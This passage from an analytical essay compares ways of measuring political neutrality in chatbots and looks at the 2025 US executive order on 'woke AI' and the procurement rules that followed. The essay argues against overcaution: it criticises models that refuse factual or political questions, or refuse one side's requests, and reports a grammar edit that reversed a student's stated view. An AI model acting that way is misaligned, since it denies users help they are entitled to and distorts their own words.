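Stray and colleagues justify the definition by arguing that neutrality is meant to keep people on both sides trusting the same source. They also expect the measure to be hard to cheat, since people will object if an answer makes their own case badly or the other side's case dishonestly. Both sides could still have rejected models' answers, because people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them.

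### Twenty issues and 1,600 answers

For each issue, the researchers adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. Five models answered each question in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it and a balanced one. To make the balanced answer, it condensed the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length, then added a short opening and a closing that took no side. The researchers varied which side came first. This produced eight answers to each of 200 questions, or 1,600 in total, each kept to about 150 words.

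The study included 7,434 people in the United States. Each person stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each without knowing which model wrote it, and rated their agreement with seven statements about the answer and the AI behind it, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response," scored from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement. To summarize across issues, the researchers labeled one side of each issue conservative and the other liberal.

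| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it was on the frontier | Issues on which it was the neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
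| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by only about one point in a hundred, averaged over all issues. On every issue, at least one of the eight kinds of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer was the neutral one on 12 of the 20 issues, whether the researchers compared the two sides' approval by gap, ratio or minimum.

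A score of 0.75 corresponds to "agree" and 0.5 to "neither agree nor disagree," so 0.68 indicates mild approval. But even answers that took the rater's own side averaged only about 0.75. Balanced answers therefore scored around 0.06 lower with each side, and at most 0.02 lower on the statement "This AI response is fair." Stray and colleagues conclude that a balanced model could be popular even among partisans. That is plausible, but participants never had to choose between a balanced assistant and one that agreed with them, and a small difference in approval could decide which one people use.

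Balanced answers did worse than average on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all. But even at equal length, shortening may have weakened one side's case more than the other's, which could also explain the drops. Some participants did object to balance itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin."

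Very low ratings, averaging at most 0.25 over the seven statements, were fairly rare. Participants gave them to 4% of balanced answers, 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones.

### Which way do the defaults lean?

The default answers of four of the five models were more popular with the liberal side, and GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, at 12 points. This gap must come from what the default answers contained, not from a general distrust of AI among conservatives, because GPT-5.4's balanced answers did almost equally well with both sides.

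Grok 4.1 had the smallest average gap of the five, at one point, which matched that of the balanced answers. But on 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer was at least as popular with both sides and more popular with one. Grok's answers leaned toward the liberal side on abortion and affirmative action and toward the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy. These leans largely canceled out in the average.

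Other models' leans also varied by issue. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most default answers were more popular with conservatives. A single figure for a model's political lean can therefore mislead a user who cares about one issue.

Charged questions, such as the dataset's "Why isn't affirmative action racist?", lowered approval, especially of default answers. A model can lose the approval of people who reject the question's premise by accepting it, or seem dismissive to people who share the premise by challenging it. The study doesn't separate these explanations. Participants were also paid to judge answers to other people's questions, and someone who had asked the question in anger might react differently.

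### How far the approval results reach

The definition identifies the best response to a prompt, but PARETO has only about 19 raters per response, too few to judge each response separately. The researchers therefore pooled the ten questions on each issue, which gives about 90 raters per side for each kind of answer if the sides are equally large. Differences of a few points on a single issue could easily be due to chance, but the averages over 20 issues are much more reliable.

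The frontier also includes only the eight kinds of answer that the researchers tested. Another kind might do better than the balanced answer with both sides, so the study identifies only the most neutral of those eight. The comparison with the defaults also favors the balanced answers, because GPT-5.4 wrote them using a careful two-step procedure, while the default instructions said little beyond the length and format. The default scores therefore show how models behaved when nobody asked for balance, not how balanced they could be.

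All participants came from an online recruitment service, and most were women. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and each participant read single answers rather than having a conversation. It remains unknown whether a model could keep both sides' approval over ten rounds of argument, or in a country with several large parties.

Approval is also different from accuracy, since a false claim that both sides liked would raise an answer's score. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values partly for this reason, and they leave testing whether opponents' objections push answers toward the truth to future work.

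### Counting the people who feel represented

PARETO divides people into two sides on each issue, so someone who thinks the state should pay for college, but only for poorer students, has to join one side or the other. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu et al., 2026) instead derives the groups from people's own opinions. Its test, OvertonBench, measures how many of those groups feel that an answer represents them.

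The study recruited 1,208 people, chosen to match the US population, and used 60 questions about politics and personal values. Each participant wrote their own view on three of the questions and rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' answers represented it. Participants also voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

The votes determine the groups. A clustering algorithm puts people who voted alike together and chooses the number of groups that separates them most clearly. An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented." For question x,

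coverage(x) = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found,

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions.

On gun control, for example, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% wanted some regulation but also affirmed gun rights. An answer that represented only these two groups would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each group by its size would raise the score to 0.66 (0.61 + 0.05), because the two groups include about two-thirds of the participants.

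After adjustment for differences between questions, the models' scores ranged from 0.350 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to only 0.687. The weighted scores are perhaps more troubling, because only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than the 0.524 that a hypothetical model would get by representing just the largest group on every question.

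These low figures partly reflect how strict the test is. A group with an average rating of 3.9 counts as entirely unrepresented, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that other cutoffs barely changed the models' ranking. The groups can also be tiny. About 60 people answered each question, and the political questions produced 9.6 groups on average, or roughly six people per group, so one person's rating can decide whether an answer covers a viewpoint.

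The ranking also depended heavily on the subject. Of the eight models, o4-mini scored highest on the 15 political questions (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 scored lowest (0.219). On the other 45 questions, DeepSeek V3 scored highest (0.492) and o4-mini scored second lowest (0.395). DeepSeek V3 also had the highest overall score, so a developer who used that score to choose a model for political questions would have picked the one that did worst on them.

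### Do answers with more views seem more slanted?

The political questions come from an earlier study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who asked people which party a model's answer favored. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall teaches, reports that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. After a small change to the prompt, users saw many models' answers as more neutral and trusted them more.

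Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared the two studies' results on the seven models and 15 questions they shared. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, and the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41. For example, o4-mini had the best coverage on these questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier study.

However, seven models are too few to establish a trade-off. A correlation of −0.41 among seven points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be positive. It is safer to conclude that the two measures don't track each other closely. A single moderate answer can seem unslanted while leaving out most views, and an answer that covers many views can seem slanted if most of them are popular with one party.

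The balanced answers in PARETO are also evidence against a strict trade-off, because they included both sides and got nearly equal approval. But they included only two views. Adding more views won't reduce an answer's coverage as long as everyone already represented still feels represented, but it may lower approval by making the answer longer and placing people's views alongside ones they dislike.

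Perceived slant also relies on the assumption that people disagree along party lines. In PARETO, most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. Opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the left–right divide. An answer about unions could therefore seem fair to members of both parties and still seem biased to most people who dislike unions.

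### When a model does the grading

Surveying thousands of people after every update would be slow and expensive, so developers mostly use language models as graders. Anthropic's test, Paired Prompts, gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as to argue for the Democratic and the Republican approach to health care. A grader checks whether the two responses are equally helpful, deep and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

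The 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks that included essays, analysis and funny stories. The grader scored even-handedness and separately recorded how often responses acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

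Anthropic regards the first four models as about equally even-handed, but they differed more in how often they acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Llama 4 had by far the lowest score for even-handedness, yet it acknowledged opposing views in 31% of responses, more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two measures can differ because a model can write two equally persuasive essays without mentioning a counterargument in either, or mention counterarguments to only one side.

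The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged its own responses along with its competitors'. Anthropic checked the grades by having other models grade a sample. On even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other on 85%. The high agreement is reassuring about consistency, but models trained on similar text may share blind spots, and two graders can agree because both missed the same loaded phrase.

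Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one of the responses only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. Claude marked such pairs down because that response didn't do what the user asked. Neither standard is absurd, but they reward different behavior, so Llama 4's 66% depends partly on which one the grader uses.

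Differences in system prompts also weaken the comparison between companies. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt on even-handedness, and Grok 4 and Llama 4 had their own prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none. GPT-5's 89% is therefore a poor guide to what a ChatGPT user would have seen.

Developers have since replaced most of these models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Its refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and for arguments to convince the user of a position. Anthropic announced a newer model in *Claude Fable 5.2*, so these figures don't describe its latest one.

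These scores are near the test's maximum, but that doesn't show that political bias has nearly disappeared. Anthropic updates the evaluation from time to time, which changes older models' results, so comparing a 2025 score with a 2026 one would be misleading. The scores also don't measure how conservatives or liberals would judge the answers.

### Bias on five dimensions

OpenAI grades single answers rather than pairs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five versions from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, served as the grader and looked for five faults:

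- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing without a valid reason

Each answer gets a bias score from 0 to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. The answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero, so the scale has no clear point at which bias ends.

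As in PARETO, models did worst on charged questions. Charged liberal questions pulled answers away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This study measured what the models wrote, while PARETO measured how readers reacted, so the effect of charged questions is less likely to come from either method alone. Both results also suggest that a test made up of polite survey questions would overstate a model's neutrality.

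OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because that total includes answers about recipes and computer code, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The estimate also relies on the same automatic grading, in which an OpenAI model evaluates the company's own products.

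### Why one model gets different marks

The measures give different results partly because they score different things. Approval and coverage each rate one answer, Paired Prompts rates two answers together, and the published figures are averages over many topics. Here is how four ways of handling the college question would probably score.

| Behavior | Equal approval | Coverage of views | Perceived slant | Paired Prompts |
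|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss it | Equal but low | None | Little | Poor, counted as a refusal |
| Proposes a moderate compromise to everyone | Fairly equal, not high | One view | Little | Poor, if the user asked for an argument |
| Argues whichever side the user requests | High with one side, low with the other | One view | Strong in each answer | Good |
| Describes six different views | Uncertain, because of length and content | High | Depends on which views it includes | Good, if equally thorough for both requests |

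Because of the third behavior, a model can score 97% for even-handedness and still produce answers that half the population rejects. In PARETO, some answers were written to take a side, and people on the other side rated them below 0.5. A user who asks for a persuasive essay wants a one-sided answer, so this is not a defect in the model. But a high Paired Prompts score is little evidence of how the model will answer when someone asks an open question and expects a balanced reply.

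The same difference may explain Grok's results. Grok 4 scored 96% on Paired Prompts, while Grok 4.1's default answers reached the frontier on just one issue in PARETO. The model may have changed between versions. But a model could easily do well on Paired Prompts and badly on PARETO, because Paired Prompts rewards giving both political sides equally good help, while PARETO compares readers' approval of an answer with their approval of the alternatives.

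Training a model to improve one of these numbers can make its answers worse. GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals. Making the answers worse for liberals until both sides gave 0.60 would remove the gap without pleasing any more conservatives. Maximum equal approval rules this out by requiring the answer to be on the frontier, but only if someone has tested a better answer for comparison.

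## Who decides what counts as neutral, and what does neutrality cost?

Anyone who tests a model's neutrality has to choose the topics. Stray and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI each drew up their own list. A model could do well on all three lists and still take sides on a question that none of them includes. Training a neutral chatbot also requires someone to decide which questions are contested and which views are reasonable enough to present. Developers make most of those decisions, and since July 2025 the US government has tried to influence those decisions as a customer.

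### Rules that developers write

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains OpenAI's rules for its models, describes objectivity as a default that "can only be overridden by explicit instructions." A user can therefore ask ChatGPT for a one-sided essay, but the model isn't supposed to shift toward the user's politics because of hints in the conversation. OpenAI also promises never to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity." In an earlier announcement, OpenAI said models should avoid "steering users with an agenda."

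Besides Claude's system prompt and trained traits, Anthropic has broader rules in a document it calls Claude's constitution, which lists values that Claude must weigh "in no particular order." They include equal treatment of all individuals and protection of vulnerable groups, which can support opposite conclusions on affirmative action. Anthropic's list leaves the weighing to Claude, so the result depends on what Claude learned in training.

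Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The company concedes that a model can't work out which trade-offs to make between values just by being more intelligent. That is a good reason to write the rules down, but it also means that OpenAI's staff have no special expertise that entitles them to settle such questions for everyone else. Public consultations help only a little as long as the company decides which results to adopt.

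Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that Anthropic addresses its constitution mainly to Claude and that the document underplays the effects on people. OpenAI writes mainly for human readers. Defenders of both companies can reply that publishing any such document improves on the hidden aggregation of ordinary reward learning. Outsiders can at least tell whether a slanted answer breaks the company's rules or follows them. But the rules describe a goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet it.

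### What the White House order requires

The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids models to manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

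That exception makes the second principle partly a disclosure rule. A vendor can comply by disclosing a model's ideological judgments, for example by sharing its system prompt or test results. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to private customers.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into instructions for agencies. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. New contracts for language models must include both principles. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also request system prompts, bias test results, and details of any changes made to satisfy foreign regulators.

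If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The instructions lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends them.

Neither document contains a list of contested topics or a score that a model must reach. Vought suggests tests with pairs of political prompts, which would have the same blind spot as Anthropic's Paired Prompts.

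### From the order to contracts

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its guidance in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, drafted a contract clause. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major objections to the clause, including its "unbiased AI principles." Palantir wanted the GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

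The GSA issued a milder version of the June draft in late September. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the new version dropped the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments." Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content." It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems the vendor had not yet fixed.

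Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah" and said they reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The clause still requires contractors to provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the principles.

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, so formal rulemaking still has to follow. The next day, the Pentagon issued its own guidance. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the guidance calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies sample contract language for enforcing both principles. Military departments and other Pentagon bodies can adapt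 that language to the risks of a purchase. The order is therefore still in force in late 2026, but a vendor's obligations under it depend on which agency is buying.

Meanwhile, developers had been changing their products, or at least how they described them. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to discourage persuasive rhetoric. Claude was also supposed to pass the "Ideological Turing Test," which means presenting an opposing view so well that its supporters would think the writer shared it. The timing doesn't prove that the order caused the change. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* raised similar doubts about OpenAI's changes in February 2025, a few months before the order. OpenAI said the changes had no political motive.

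### Can a demand for neutrality be partisan?

The order's critics can point to its text, which calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI and treats the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. All three of its examples of biased models show biases that conservatives complain about. On the day of the signing, Trump said that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A model that favored conservative dogmas would also violate the second principle, but nothing in the order suggests that officials should look for one.

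The think tank Brookings contrasts President Trump's order with President Biden's, which warned that irresponsible use of AI could deepen inequality and discrimination. Trump called that approach toxic ideology. Both presidents claimed to be removing bias from AI, though each considered the other's goals biased.

The two principles can also conflict. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly a question for research. A model that accurately summarizes the studies satisfies the first principle, but an official could cite the order's description of DEI to argue that the same answer violates the second. Vought's restatement of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI," which makes its wording more even-handed, but the order itself still contains those words.

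The order's defenders also have a reasonable case. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which is a plain error whatever one thinks of diversity. Most models' default answers in PARETO pleased the liberal side more, so pressure from conservatives might make models more balanced. An elected government answers to voters, unlike a company, and like any buyer it may decide what to buy.

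These are good reasons for the government to test models before buying them, but they don't justify a rule that mentions only one side's dogmas. If a later president banned models that favored "dogmas such as nationalism," many supporters of the present order would surely call that partisan, even if the rest of the text stayed the same.

Vague wording makes such uses easier. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people." Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thinks the shorter GSA clause leaves less room for political abuse but doesn't rule it out. Even if no official abuses the clause, a vendor that can lose a contract at any time has a reason to remove whatever might cause offense, and the public would then see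 the model change without seeing any government demand.

### Slant under a neutral label

Readers who know a newspaper is conservative can allow for its slant, but they have no reason to do this with a source they believe is neutral. A convincing claim of neutrality therefore makes any remaining slant more persuasive.

Choosing which facts to include is probably the easiest way to hide a bias. If asked whether the state should pay for college, a chatbot might reply that graduates earn more on average and that public funding costs taxpayers money. Both statements are true, but both support making students pay. TechRadar calls the choice of what to include an editorial decision, even when an algorithm makes it. Such choices also affect answers to questions that don't look political. Gârbacea notes that models tend to describe a Western wedding when users ask what a wedding looks like.

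Wording can also favor a side. "Free college" and "taxpayer-funded college" describe the same policy, but they suit different sides. Users may notice a loaded term in a model's answer, but they are less likely to notice one that the model has added to their own writing.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and language models revised 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave three models the same first drafts and feedback, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to grammar corrections only. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students did, mostly toward support for self-driving cars, while the students' small changes went in various directions.

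In one case, a student concluded that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons." Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, reversed the comparison by writing that the "drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits." Someone who trusted such a grammar check could publish a view they don't hold.

Refusals can also favor one side even when the overall refusal rate is low. Suppose a model gets 500 requests for conservative arguments and 500 for liberal ones, and refuses 20, or 2% of the total. If all 20 refusals concern the same side, the model refuses 4% of that side's requests and none of the other's. The White House order describes a case of this kind, in which a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups.

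Much of this slant is unintentional, and the existing rules are weakest there. The order forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, and OpenAI's promise about system messages also concerns intentional acts. In its constitution, Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude tries to influence people in ways it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing." None of these would catch a slant that a reward model has learned from its raters. Publishing the system prompt wouldn't reveal it either, because the slant isn't in the prompt.

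Defenders of neutrality can reply that aggregated and personalized models have hidden slants too, and that a developer who claims to be neutral at least gives critics a standard to apply. This argument is persuasive for refusals and unequal effort, which auditors can detect with paired requests. Bias in what an answer includes is harder to check, because the auditor needs an independent idea of what a complete answer would contain.

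### False balance on a fact and on a value

The best-known objection to neutrality is that it creates false balance by presenting a weak position as equal to a strong one. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of question.

The first example is the factual question of whether humans are the main cause of recent global warming. The evidence has settled this, although part of the public disagrees. An answer that gives both positions equal space leads readers to think scientists are evenly divided. Defining neutrality as maximum equal approval could even favor such an answer, as these invented approval scores show.

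| Answer | People who accept the finding | People who reject it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are the main cause | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| The cause is still open | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

Each group prefers a different answer, so both answers are on the Pareto frontier. The false one is chosen because it has the smaller approval gap between the groups. Developers therefore have to decide whether a question is factual before they look for an answer that both sides approve of.

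The order's first principle also supports this view, since it calls for uncertainty only where *reliable* information is incomplete or contradictory, and public disagreement alone doesn't meet that condition. But someone has to judge which information is reliable, and an official who regards a finding as ideological might treat it as an open question. Treating a settled fact as open takes a side, because it helps whoever the evidence is against.

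Most of the false-balance objection doesn't apply to a value question, such as whether the state should pay for college, because giving each side equal space doesn't misrepresent the values at stake. The objection still applies to the factual claims each side makes. If opponents of public funding argued that grants have no effect on graduation rates, and good studies found that they do, a balanced answer would have to correct that claim.

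Defenders of neutrality can accept all this and aim for balance only on values. But if one side's usual case relies on more false claims than the other's, an accurate answer will correct that side more often, and its supporters will probably find the answer biased and approve of it less. So a developer can't promise both accuracy on every question and equal satisfaction for every political group.

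### A source for everyone, or flatter opinions?

In PARETO, both sides mildly approved of balanced answers, which gives some support to the hope that opponents can share a source. Such a source would show people the opposing case, which an assistant that agrees with each user might never do. But people may approve of an answer without moving closer to their opponents.

Another danger is that people will stop expressing opinions at all. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States, all native English speakers, to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. In the second group, 28 people wrote most of the essay themselves and used the model only for information or advice, or not at all. The other 27 were heavy users who relied on it to generate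 much of the text. GPT-4o then classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of a model than among people who wrote without one. This is a relative increase, so a share of 40%, for example, would rise to about 68%. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as those without a model.

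The finding is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment usually provides, because participants were randomly given access to the model but chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let a chatbot write for them, and they would have written more neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. The study also used a single question, to which "it depends" is a natural answer, and a language model judged the results. It shows that heavy users handed in more neutral essays, but not that the model changed their beliefs.

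When the models edited essays on self-driving cars, they moved a varied set of arguments toward one side, which suggests that making opinions more alike doesn't always make them neutral. A society in which everyone leans slightly the same way may look less polarized even though it has lost much of its disagreement.

Abdulhai and colleagues found a related shift in scientific peer review. They studied thousands of papers submitted to a major AI conference in 2026, each with one review that detection software classified as human-written and one it classified as generated by a language model. The generated reviews scored papers one point higher on average and placed less emphasis on clarity and significance. If many reviewers use similar models, their judgments become less independent of one another.

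Defenders can note that people who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays similar to those of people who had no model. The problem may come from letting a model write one's opinion rather than from reading a neutral answer before forming it. A chatbot that stays neutral when someone asks a question can still argue firmly when the same person wants help defending a view. If it stays neutral then too, a lawmaker could receive 10,000 letters about college funding without learning what the senders think.

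### When people need an answer

Developers no longer assume that abstaining has no downsides, even though it looks cautious. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude never to see an unhelpful response as an "automatically safe choice." The direct downsides it lists include failing to provide useful information or perspectives and failing to help people reach important resources.

Neutrality can do serious harm when a system abstains on whole topics instead of particular questions. Suppose a pregnant woman asks how late in pregnancy abortion is legal in her state. Abortion is contested, but her question has a factual answer, and she may have only days to act on it. A model that declines to discuss the topic, or responds with a summary of the moral debate, leaves her worse off than a search engine would. The harm is small for someone who can call a doctor or lawyer and greatest for people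 with nobody else to ask.

Adding moral commentary can be another way of not answering. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Model Spec, the model should write the plan, and it would break the rules if it stressed that the user needs to justify the business ethically. Critics may object that helping isn't neutral either, since the plan could lead to more smoking. OpenAI's answer relies on intellectual freedom, which some of those critics will rank lower than OpenAI does.

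Neutrality is harder to defend when the user wants a verdict on the values themselves. A voter may have an hour to decide on a ballot measure about college funding, and a fair summary of both sides might leave them still undecided. Defenders of neutrality can reply that a model can help without giving a verdict. It can ask what matters most to the voter, then explain that someone who cares mainly about equal access has good reason to vote yes, and someone who cares mainly about taxes has good reason to vote no. This takes more effort from the voter, and the model still influences the vote by choosing which considerations to mention.

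For elections, though, the harm from giving a verdict is unusually large. If five million people asked the same model how to vote and 2% changed their minds because of its recommendation, 100,000 votes would shift, more than enough to decide a close ballot measure. A voter who gets no recommendation loses some convenience, while the pregnant woman who gets no answer may lose the chance to make her own decision.

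## Which contested questions call for which response?

Abstaining does far more harm on some questions than on others, so a developer might do better to aggregate on some, personalize on others and stay neutral on the rest than to use one approach for all of them. This requires a rule for deciding which approach each question gets.

### Personalization within limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, sort possible adaptations by who has authority over them. The law rules out material such as incitement to genocide, whatever users or companies want. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, and users can change whatever the company leaves open, such as style or reading level. An earlier version, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), already had three tiers.

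Under this scheme, companies mostly decide which political views their models can express. One might let users tune a model to the far left or far right, while another might allow only centrist positions. This reflects who decides today, but it gives companies little guidance on which positions to allow.

Gârbacea offers more guidance with a proposal called bounded personalization, which sorts the behaviors themselves.

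| Behavior | Examples | May it vary by user? |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Tone, length, format, level of expertise | Yes, freely |
| Value-laden or sensitive matters | Political and moral topics, emotionally charged situations, vulnerable users | Yes, with transparency, user control and safeguards |
| Facts, safety and harm to others | Misinformation, safety-critical information, content that hurts third parties | No, whatever the user prefers |

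The table is based on the idea that behavior with mainly internal effects concerns only the user, while behavior with external effects also concerns other people.

### Political advice has effects on others

Suppose a voter asks an assistant for help with a ballot measure on college funding, and the assistant knows that the voter cares about low taxes. The vote also affects students who need the money, so advice that fits the voter's values is less of a private matter than it looks.

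Gârbacea counts emphasis, style and tone as internal effects. In this case, though, most of the advice lies in the emphasis. An answer with three sentences on taxes and one on equal access could change a vote even if every statement in it is true.

Almost nothing could be personalized if any effect on other people ruled it out. Even career advice affects a user's family, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) identifies several groups of stakeholders for a chatbot that helps students find a university program. Kirk and colleagues mention a narrower standard, John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows people to do as they like unless they harm others. Voting for lower taxes isn't a harm in Mill's sense, so this standard would permit the tailored advice. It would also permit an assistant to tell every voter what they want to hear, because each answer is harmless on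 its own and the damage comes from millions of them together.

Private disputes raise the same difficulty. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tailor advice to a user's values and treat none of the 19 values in their questionnaire as inherently good or bad. A manager who values power most would get advice that reflects that priority, and an employee might have to live with the consequences.

Gârbacea's middle tier is a sensible place for such cases, but someone has to decide how strong its safeguards should be. Gârbacea suggests satisfying users as far as possible while guaranteeing some diversity of views. As a formula, this could mean choosing the policy that maximizes

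average of r_u(y), subject to average of D(y) ≥ c,

where r_u is the user's personal reward, D measures how well an answer covers opposing views, and c is the required minimum. With c at zero, this is pure personalization. With c near its maximum, everybody gets an answer that covers the full range of views. Some users want to hear opposing views anyway, as Gârbacea points out, but for the others the value of c has to come from somebody else.

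### Setting the limits is a group decision

The same limits apply to everyone who uses the assistant, so people who disagree about them need a way to settle on one set. Gârbacea argues that nobody can aggregate diverse preferences without imposing value choices, but then relies on "transparent deliberation and contestable processes" to set the limits. Those processes also have to combine conflicting judgments. Bounded personalization leaves people fewer matters to agree on, since nobody has to vote on tone or length, but the remaining matters are the ones they disagree about most.

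Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study how a society could decide which options to permit when it may permit any number of them. They propose ruling out an option if too few people approve of it, if it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or if a clearly better option exists. To protect minorities, they let a group that makes up a share s of the population block an option if

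- nobody in the group approves of the option, and
- everyone in the group prefers the same alternatives to it, and these make up more than 1 − s of all the options.

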